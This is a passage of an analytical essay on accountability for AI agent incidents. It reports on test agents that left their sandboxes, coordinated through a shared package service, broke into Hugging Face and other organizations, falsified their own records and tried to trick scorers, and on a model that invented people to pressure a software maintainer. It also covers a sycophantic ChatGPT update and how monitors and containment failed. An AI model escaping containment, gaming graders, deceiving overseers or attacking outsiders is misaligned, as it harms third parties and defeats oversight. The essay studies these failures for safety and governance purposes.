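Even a perfect attribution tool would not settle who is accountable. If the retailer used one on the refund agent, the tool would probably select the step where the agent retrieved the old policy, because that was the earliest step whose correction would have prevented the loss. A manager might then blame the data team.

But refusing the payment would also have prevented the loss. Zhang and colleagues chose the earliest mistake because a run can contain several decisive ones and their test required a single answer. This rule is sensible for repairing software, but coming first doesn't make a mistake more blameworthy. The broad permission and the instruction to settle complaints quickly don't appear as steps, because the teams had chosen them before the run began.

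A company could make its traces more useful by recording which version of each document, permission and instruction the agent used, and who approved it. Investigators could then ask what each approver knew and whether they had the authority to make changes. But investigators would still need a reason to open the trace, and nothing had looked wrong at the retailer.

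## OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach: how warnings were lost between teams

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on June 27 and on July 5, but the work continued each time.

Most of what outsiders know about these warnings comes from OpenAI's technical report of August 26 and its companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In both, OpenAI describes its own conduct and gives far more detail about the agents than about the staff. Outside researchers also examined the agents' behaviour, but their agreed remit excluded OpenAI's response.

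### A hacking test with a shared service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. In each task, an AI model must exploit a particular weakness in software and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI runs such tests to find out how well a model can hack, and therefore which safeguards it needs. The two models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which customers could use, and a research model that only a few staff used and that OpenAI never intended to release.

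Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should have kept it off the internet and away from other agents. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to Artifactory, a package service it hosted internally. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch packages, and many agents used the same credential to access it.

The trouble began in training, before the July tests. On May 12, an agent that could not find a file it needed left a note in Artifactory, the package service, asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own, and Artifactory became an unofficial message board. By May 26, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

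Over the next eight weeks, evidence of what the agents were doing reached OpenAI staff five times.

| Date | Who had the evidence | How they classified it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team that OpenAI hasn't named | Probably as odd model behaviour | No publicly known action |
| June 27 | Security responders and on-call staff | As a security alert caused by a test | The evaluation continued |
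| July 5–7 | Incident responders and their leaders | As a service outage, then a break-in to that service | Staff repaired the service and evaluations resumed |
| July 16–17 | Staff who contacted Hugging Face | As a break-in at a supplier | OpenAI asked whether its own data was safe |
| July 19–20 | Security responders | As suspicious use of credentials, then as an escape by agents | Staff stopped the evaluation |

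### Late May: an internal team sees the message board

OpenAI says only that one of its internal teams saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. It does not say how they classified this or whether the team told anyone.

*Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) offers a likely explanation. Singh argues that each group saw the agents' activity as a different kind of problem, which called for a different response. A researcher reading a transcript would see unexpected model behaviour, a security system would register suspicious network traffic, and an infrastructure operator would notice a faulty service. If the team in May were researchers, they may have seen the message board as something to correct in training. They would then have had little reason to warn the people who ran Artifactory.

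### June 27: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual scanning of its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way to move through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

This was probably OpenAI's best chance to prevent the breach, because the same people now knew about both the message board and the suspicious network activity. It is unclear why they let the test run. An alert about hacking may have seemed normal during a test of hacking. They also apparently did not know that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory the day before. Responders discovered that access only in July.

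Hindsight makes it easy to judge the on-call staff too harshly. Perrow warned that accident investigations must also look at cases where the same warning signs led to nothing. OpenAI has not published how often its hacking tests set off harmless alerts. If this happened dozens of times a month, failing to act on one more alert would be an understandable mistake, but it would be much harder to excuse if such alerts were rare.

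### July 5–7: staff repair the service and restart the tests

Late on July 4, the agents' heavy use of Artifactory made it unavailable. While investigating the next day, responders found an unauthorized administrator account. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. A rebuilt version was running early on July 6, and OpenAI reported the underlying flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

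The response was quick and fairly thorough for a break-in, but according to OpenAI, the people leading it did not know about the message board or why communication between the agents mattered. They had dealt with one way into a server. If they had known that agents were sharing discoveries about how to get out, they would have had good reason to expect another attempt.

Researchers may have failed to tell the security staff about the late-May observation, but responders learned about the message board themselves on June 27. Eight days later, the leaders of another response still did not know about it. The information seems to have been lost between two groups of responders, or between responders and their leaders, as well as between research and security, so a company could put everyone who handles incidents in one department and still have this problem.

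Rebuilding Artifactory happened to erase the message board, but it could not undo what the research model had learned when OpenAI trained it during the weeks the board existed. The company later found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for communicating through unofficial channels, which probably made them more likely to do it again. The people repairing the server could not see this, and the people training the model may not have known what the repair had left unfixed. This was a cross-stage risk, much like the retailer's refunds.

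Evaluations resumed on July 7. Agents reached the internet again just after midnight (UTC) on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online. They had a new message board later that day.

### The breach and its discovery

Over the next few days, the agents got into Hugging Face by combining previously unknown software flaws with login credentials left exposed online. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

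Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. It had reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on July 19. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. When the responders contacted Hugging Face, the company said the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server had appeared in its own investigation.

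In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Michael Dalton, an OpenAI security engineer, later told the Black Hat security conference that staff had not realized the models had broken out a second time until Hugging Face disclosed the attack (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both statements can be true, since the July 19 alert did come from OpenAI's tool. But the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement, so the July 21 statement makes OpenAI's detection sound better than it was.

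Even after OpenAI understood what had happened, it took time to stop everything. By July 23, staff had reported that all work involving this family of research models was shut down, but on July 29 they found another version still running.

### The safeguards that covered products

For the models its customers use, OpenAI has classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks before they reach the model, and written instructions that tell agents to stay within bounds. In its coding product, a second model can review risky actions. OpenAI also monitored models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, in many of its training runs and most internal use of coding agents. None of these protections applied to the ExploitGym evaluations.

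OpenAI said in its July statement that it had left its product safeguards off to measure what the models could do. That is a good reason to switch off the classifiers, which would have blocked the test, but a much weaker reason to go without monitors, which can alert a person without changing the model's behaviour. OpenAI says its monitoring had historically focused on internal coding rather than research. Its most capable model therefore ran with less supervision than the models it sold.

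OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has now would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI used these monitors in its investigation and improved their ability to spot the kinds of behaviour involved, so they would naturally do well on this incident. The estimate doesn't show how well they would detect a new kind of escape.

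An earlier alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. Staff had received alerts on June 27 and July 5, and the evaluations still went ahead. Monitoring the agents' reasoning would have had an advantage over those alerts because the agents often wrote down what they were trying to do. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized". A responder might dismiss strange network traffic as part of a hacking test, but would find it harder to dismiss a written statement like that.

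### Were the models to blame?

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the most detailed account of the agents. Two of the researchers work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the new message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others.

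OpenAI's July statement said that the agents had been looking for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it, but they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

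The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues studied contained successful attempts. All the attempts they noticed were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to settle accountability by reading traces, which are useful only if the agent cannot alter them.

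These findings support the view that the models were misaligned, meaning that they pursued goals their developers did not intend. Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task or unethical and took part anyway, so they had not simply misunderstood the limits. Of the 533 agents on the message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in, although a few refused. About 5% of the agents involved were running GPT-5.6 Sol, so the problem was not confined to one experimental model.

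But the models' behaviour depended heavily on choices people had made. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the test's creators thought that many tasks were impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them might have prevented much of the trouble, but the decision would have been difficult because a test of a model's maximum ability needs very hard tasks, which can look impossible until a model solves them.

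OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for exploiting weaknesses in their environment, and that this behaviour had increased during one of the runs that produced the research model. In later experiments, the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software.

Even this might not have been enough. Simply dividing the 700 attackers by 100 leaves seven, and it took only one agent to start the message board. The real number might have been lower, because agents recruited one another. Still, safer behaviour by most agents is a poor substitute for a sandbox when a company launches tens of thousands of agents, as OpenAI did in July.

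### Was the sandbox too weak?

Weak containment most directly explains how the agents got out. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents found flaws in Artifactory that nobody knew about. The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* quotes the company's president as writing that it had "underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities" of its models. On that account, OpenAI made a technical misjudgment, and a clearer division of duties would not have revealed the flaws.

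This explains the first escape much better than the second. By July 6, OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of Artifactory. After the breach, it removed Artifactory from this research environment. Removing it on July 6 would have closed the route the agents used, but it would also have stopped some legitimate research, and the agents might have found another route. The sandbox was weak in July partly because the people repairing it did not know what they were defending it against.

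### Did anyone own the risk?

Singh's explanation is about the decision to restart. He worries that once a service is working again, people may treat the repair as reason enough to carry on, without asking what the earlier failures mean for the evaluation as a whole. He compares this to the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA.

The comparison fits June 27 better than July 7. In June, on-call staff knew that the agents were doing something unexpected and decided it was acceptable. The leaders of the July response had never heard of the message board, so they could not have become used to it. Their position was closer to Vaughan's structural secrecy, because the information had not reached them. The shuttle engineers also had years to get used to damaged O-rings, whereas these events took a few weeks.

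Singh recommends that a safety team receive the findings from both research and security before anyone restarts an evaluation, and that it have the authority to refuse the restart. The company would have to write down its reasons for going ahead. In July, such a team could have combined the observation from May, the network alert from June and the takeover of Artifactory. Together, these showed that agents were cooperating, reaching the internet and taking control of OpenAI's own systems, although none alone showed that agents would attack another company.

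OpenAI's response to the incident suggests that nobody clearly had this job. The company has since promised to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving models and who can stop a run or approve a restart, which it would have less need to do if it had already settled these questions. In its technical report, OpenAI writes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the companion post, published the same day, it writes "should have", which is much closer to admitting fault.

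Clear ownership would have helped most on July 7, four days before the breach of Hugging Face, by giving someone a chance to stop the evaluations. But a risk owner who had seen all the evidence might still have decided that the repaired service was safe enough, particularly if stopping would have delayed a product.

### Warnings that reached executives

Some evidence suggests that senior people at OpenAI had already faced a similar choice. Months before the breach, two employees emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said no new security measures followed. This account comes from *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), Business Standard's reprint of a New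 York Times report by journalists who had seen the messages.

The warning reached people who could act on it, and they chose to move quickly. This is a serious problem for any account that blames only poor communication. It is also a reason to be careful with OpenAI's own explanation, since a company may find it less embarrassing to admit confusion between teams than a decision by its leaders.

The emails were about monitoring in general and do not show that executives knew about the message board. The later warnings were about particular events. The failures to act on the emails and on the later warnings probably both mattered, and the first may have contributed to the second, because better monitoring could have shown responders what the agents were doing. By Thompson's standard, failing to foresee this particular attack would not excuse the executives, because two employees had told them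 that tests were running without enough supervision, and an unnoticed escape is a fairly predictable result.

Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that staff had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some came to think that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. The staff worried that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain the company's secrets, which is a different danger from agents getting out. The report is therefore better evidence of OpenAI's priorities than of what caused this breach.

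OpenAI disputes that it ignored concerns. A spokesperson said the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising problems, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The summary also includes employees' claims that Brockman and the chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make many of the day-to-day security decisions. These claims do not establish that either of them answered the emails or took part in the decisions of June and July.

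### Decisions that remain unexplained

OpenAI's timeline gives the minute when the agents first reached the internet after the repair, but it does not identify who approved the restart on July 7, what evidence that person had, or whether anyone objected.

The June decision is also hard to assess. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which leaves unclear whether they had the authority to stop the run themselves. If they did, the main question is why they didn't use it, but if they could only advise, the person who received their advice may bear more responsibility. It is also unclear whether the team that saw the message board in May tried to warn anyone, and who decided that the monitors would not cover these evaluations.

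OpenAI also did not publish the exact instructions it gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Wijk and colleagues reported that OpenAI told each agent to use only the intended weakness and warned that other methods would fail, so the instructions probably did not invite the attack. But outsiders still cannot check how clearly the instructions ruled out leaving the sandbox.

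OpenAI's statement that the message board was "not apparent" to the leaders of its response does not show which office needs to change, the same weakness that Thompson saw in the September 11 commission's report. The company says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings, and it may explain more, either voluntarily or because state officials require it to. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the breach and that other state attorneys general have asked it to preserve internal documents.

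## Anthropic's test breaches: what a lab and its contractor each assumed

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 led Anthropic, the lab that makes the Claude models, to search its own records for similar breaches. Staff began on July 23 and stopped all the company's hacking tests the same day. By the next day they had found three incidents in which Claude broke into real organizations' systems. All three happened in test environments built by Irregular, an outside company that creates and helps run some of Anthropic's security tests.

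Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six runs had led to break-ins, four of them at the same organization. The earliest incidents Anthropic then knew of dated from April. Anthropic published a reassessment on September 9 that added a fourth incident, from January, also in an environment that Irregular had built.

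| Model | Runs | What it did outside the test | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and carried on |
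| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | Decided that the internet was simulated and carried on |
| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The July report did not mention the deleted records. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organizations it then knew about, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

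### A statement about someone else's network

In each test, Claude had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's network. Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. But Irregular's environment had a live internet connection, which neither company knew, according to Anthropic.

Anthropic was therefore describing a network that Irregular controlled. The description would have been true if Irregular had sealed the environment, and Anthropic could have told Claude which systems were off limits if it had known about the connection. Instead, Claude was told that it couldn't reach real companies when it could. This was a cross-stage risk like the retailer's refunds, except that no executive was in charge of both sides.

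Anthropic attributes the open connection to both a "misunderstanding" with Irregular and a "misconfiguration", which would be different failures. In a misconfiguration, someone tries to close the connection but makes a mistake that a technical check can catch. In a misunderstanding, the two companies may have had different ideas of what the environment should allow or who would secure it, and each may have done its job as it understood it. The July report doesn't explain who was supposed to close the connection or who was supposed to check it. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular calls for rigorous and carefully controlled testing and promises a white paper.

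### The checks that nobody made

Anthropic lists several measures that could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. The last check in this table follows from the Opus 4.7 incident and is not on Anthropic's list.

| Check | Who could have made it | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Test every route to the internet before the first run | Either company | Found the open connection before a model used it |
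| Monitor the logs during each run | Either company | Stopped a run early, since these lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours |
| Read transcripts or network logs more thoroughly afterwards | Either company | Revealed the problem months sooner |
| Tell Claude which systems it may touch | Anthropic, which wrote the instructions | Probably kept Claude off the internet, in Anthropic's view |
| Look up the fictional company's name | Irregular, which chose it | Shown that a real website used the same name |

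The check before the first run would have been the most reliable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts. Only six of the 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500, led to a break-in. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have missed all six more than half the time. One attempt to connect to an outside website from inside the environment would have exposed the fault, however rarely a model exploited it.

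Either company could have made that attempt. Neither did, perhaps because each left it to the other, like the two departments at Leveson's steel plant and many of the developers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed. Irregular could reasonably have expected Anthropic, which knew its models best, to specify how much containment they needed, and Anthropic could reasonably have expected a specialist to supply the sealed network that its instructions described. This is an inference, because the July report doesn't describe what the two companies had agreed.

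Anthropic's explanations concern its priorities. A test containing only fictional companies can seem low-risk. Anthropic had started a large effort to strengthen its security in April, but it admits that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, which another company controlled in these tests.

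### Why the search began only in July

Staff had lacked a reason to look for breaches, because nothing had appeared to be broken and signs of hacking would have seemed normal in a hacking test, as they may have at OpenAI. The search was not especially hard, and staff found three incidents within about a day. Anthropic calls the review proactive, which is fair in that no victim had contacted the company, but by then the January break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months.

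The first search was also incomplete. The AI agents Anthropic used to find the relevant transcripts missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff discovered the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR's upcoming independent review.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those more closely. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. That result is reassuring, but it depends partly on one Claude model's judgment of another. When Anthropic tested a different set of monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

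### Anthropic changes its explanation

In its July report, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", a harness being the software that runs a model during a test. In its view, Claude had false information and acted, "arguably reasonably", as if the systems it found were part of the exercise. Anthropic also found it somewhat reassuring that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it recognized a real target.

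By September, Anthropic thought it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. The reassessment describes two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing) and recklessness (a willingness to risk harm to finish a task).

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly said the system was real in about 1% of its steps.

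The researchers also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing the package, they added stronger signs that the internet was real. This raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but hardly changed what it did. Telling it outright that it was connected to a live public system stopped it from using the original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish the package. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when given immediately before the next step, but only 40% of the time when given three turns earlier.

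The research model's decision to stop is less encouraging than it first seemed, because the model went on attacking in most replays. Opus 4.7 was more responsive to clues that nobody had authorized the attack, and attacked much less often when Anthropic added them. For that model, clearer instructions might have prevented most of the damage. The replays were artificial, and other AI models graded many of the results, so the comparisons are more trustworthy than the exact percentages.

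The change of explanation also changes who is accountable, because Anthropic and Irregular shared the operational failure but only Anthropic trained the models. A lab in this position has an obvious interest in the first explanation, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing evidence against it. Both explanations can be true. Anthropic still believes a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents, and a more cautious model could have found the open connection and not used it.

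### A British test with the internet left on

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident, but without any misunderstanding about the network. Its *Incident Report*, published on August 4, describes 122 runs of a hacking test across seven models. In ten runs, between July 25 and 28, agents acted against real people or organizations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

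AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. It had not told the agents to keep away from outsiders. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible to solve by permitted means. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents in these conditions attacked real targets.

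The model clearly seems to have mattered, as well as the conditions. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. These numbers are small, and the faulty instructions affected only some runs.

Mythos 5 again described its real targets as simulated, although this time the internet access was intentional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident with simulated tools. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every one of these replays, even though it usually said, when asked directly, that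 this would harm a real person. When the summary also told it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 replays. Anthropic's false statement about the internet therefore can't fully explain the model's conduct in Irregular's environment.

Duties were easier to trace in the British case. AISI chose the internet access, ran the test and could watch it. The developers had trained the models and allowed a trusted tester to switch off their filters. AISI acknowledges that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Much like the retailer's old refund policy, the decision had an owner but apparently no review date.

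Controlling the whole environment also helped AISI respond. Its security staff noticed unusual traffic on July 28, three days after the behaviour began, and the institute stopped every run within an hour. The detection was partly lucky, because an agent triggered the alert by using a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Less noticeable behaviour might have continued for longer.

The timing also raises the question of whether Anthropic should have warned other evaluators. Anthropic identified Mythos 5's earlier break-in on July 24, the day before AISI's agents began acting against outsiders. Its July report says it notified Irregular and the affected organizations on July 27, but mentions no warning to other evaluators testing the same model. A warning on July 24 might have led AISI to close the connection. But AISI also had OpenAI's public disclosure, which had led Anthropic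 to stop its own tests.

### What an agreement between them can settle

Anthropic wrote in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with blameless post-incident reviews, which look for faults in a system rather than people to punish. This is a sensible approach to repairs because work can begin before the companies agree on who was responsible, and Anthropic can refuse to supply a model to a tester that doesn't meet its conditions.

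It avoids the question of who was at fault by saying "as if". In August, Anthropic wrote that its internal security had not contributed to the July 30 incidents, because they occurred in a third party's environment. Anthropic also admitted in the same post that its security work had missed third-party evaluations, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. By Thompson's standard, investigators would still need to know who decided to trust the environment without testing it.

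Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, testers should seal the environment and check the seal before every evaluation, have the model look for ways out under close supervision, confirm that each task is solvable, and monitor runs as they happen. These practices make the tester responsible for a duty that either company could previously leave to the other.

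Anthropic also wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the contractor makes a mistake that renders the claim false. But Mythos 5's behaviour in the replays shows that a model may ignore an instruction. The Australian government's November 2026 guidance for leaders who authorize such tests, *Securing AI testing environments*, also warns against relying on prompts alone.

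A contract can also settle who may stop a test, who keeps the logs, how soon each side must report a problem and who pays for damage. It can't make a model behave well, and it doesn't bind the organizations that Claude broke into, which never agreed to it. Even if Irregular had promised to seal the network and pay for any breach, Anthropic would still have owed those organizations an explanation of what its model did. A promise to check is also worth little if nobody confirms that the check took place. Anthropic has said it will examine its vendors more rigorously, which gives it a way to confirm that they carried out their checks.

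Agreements are more delicate when the tester is supposed to be independent. AISI can't compel companies to share their models and depends on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). A lab that sets the conditions for testing its own models could in principle use them to rule out a test it dislikes, although nothing suggests that Anthropic has done so. AISI has avoided some of this dependence by changing its own rules. It paused its riskiest tests, restricted internet access and added live monitoring, and by October 1 it was able to resume most of its work (UK AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

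An outside review could show how Anthropic and Irregular came to misunderstand each other. Anthropic's agreement with METR initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR question Anthropic employees, who may share confidential information. As Anthropic describes it, the agreement doesn't mention access to Irregular's staff, and without their account METR would hear only Anthropic's side.

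## Failures in released products and companies' own agents

Anthropic, Irregular and AISI were deliberately testing how well a model could hack. Customers of a finished product and employees using their firm's agent mostly expect the system to work. Companies and journalists have documented five failures in such products and agents well enough to compare.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter users, and withdrew it within days. In December 2025, engineers at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, were using the company's programming agent, Kiro, when an AWS service went down. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta followed an internal agent's advice and exposed sensitive data to colleagues. That spring, Anthropic made three changes that weakened its programming agent, Claude Code. In April 2026, an agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software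 for car rental firms, from the servers of the cloud provider Railway.

| Failure | Choices that combined | Earliest known warning | Who could have stopped it | Cause the firm named | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Several training changes, tests that did not measure flattery, the decision to launch | Expert testers, before launch | Whoever approved the launch | Its own decision to trust user data over testers | Bad behaviour can block a launch |
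| Kiro outage | A role with too many permissions, engineers letting Kiro act alone | None publicly known | Whoever set the permissions, perhaps the engineers | "User error" | A colleague must review access to live systems |
| Meta exposure | An agent's unapproved post, an engineer's trust in it, access controls that let one mistake expose data | None publicly known | The engineer, or the team in charge of access | The engineer's failure to check | A security review, but no publicly known changes |
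| Claude Code decline | Product settings, a bug between several components, a new instruction | Users, from early March | Product staff, or reviewers who could see all the code | Its own three changes | Wider tests and more gradual releases |
| PocketOS deletion | A stored credential, instant deletion at Railway, an agent free to use both | Another Railway customer, 11 days earlier | Railway, PocketOS or the agent's maker | Railway named the broad credential and an old route for commands | Customers have 48 hours to undo any deletion |

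All the known early warnings came from people who could not act on them, namely testers who advised OpenAI and customers who complained.

### The testers who thought ChatGPT felt "slightly off"

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small adjustments to a model separately and then combine them. The April update combined changes to how ChatGPT used feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model for the kinds of response users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). The new version also encouraged users' anger and impulsive actions.

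Before launching the update, OpenAI had conflicting evidence. Its standard tests looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version while others keep the old one. But some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company launched the update because users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

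An A/B test is a poor way to detect flattery because users may like the flattery that misleads them. Their thumbs-up and their return the next day then count in the new version's favour. A test can also be too small to reveal rare harm. If an update seriously misled one user in 10,000, a test with 20,000 users would include about two of them, while a product with 300 million users would have 30,000.

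It is less clear that the testers' unease should have been enough to stop the launch. OpenAI had released only five major updates of this kind since May 2024, too few to judge how often a vague doubt turned out to matter. Even a clearer warning might not have stopped the launch, because concerns about a model's personality were not formally grounds for blocking one.

OpenAI may have received a clearer warning than its account suggests. The company writes that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. A New York Times investigation, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the new version felt off. According to The Decoder's summary of the investigation, the team found the version too "sycophantic" and warned against releasing it, but management approved it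 anyway. If so, managers overruled a specific warning, which is harder to excuse than misjudging a vague one.

OpenAI's leaders had also seen signs of a wider problem. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint, describes emails that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders received in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The emails came before the April update, so withdrawing it could not have removed their cause.

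OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. It did not say in its post who decides when testers' judgments conflict with the metrics.

### Claude Code and a bug that passed every check

Claude Code's users noticed its decline before Anthropic could confirm it. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

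- On March 4, staff lowered the default amount of reasoning, because long pauses made the program seem frozen. They reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26, they tried to save computing costs by clearing old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug cleared it at every later turn, so Claude kept losing its record of why it had done things. They fixed this on April 10.
- On April 16, they told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in its final answer. They removed the instruction on April 20, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in performance.

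The first two problems overlapped for 12 days, and none of the three was active between April 10 and April 16. Each also affected different users, so the reports were inconsistent, and Anthropic at first had trouble telling them apart from the usual complaints.

The bug was a cross-stage risk. Anthropic says it arose where the software that manages Claude Code's memory of a conversation, the interface through which programs use the model, and the model's extended reasoning met. It got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version.

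Afterwards, Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty changes again. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 missed it. This is only one bug, and Anthropic does not report whether Opus 4.7 would have missed it without the extra code. Still, the company plans to give its reviewer code from more parts of the system, which fits the earlier argument that a new check helps most if it uses different information.

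In August and September 2025, three infrastructure bugs had similarly worsened Claude's answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the decline initially looked like normal variation. Willison's *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* quotes the company's admission that its evaluations had not captured what users were reporting. Anthropic's privacy controls, which protected customers, had also kept the engineers responsible for repairs from reading many of the conversations they needed to find the faults.

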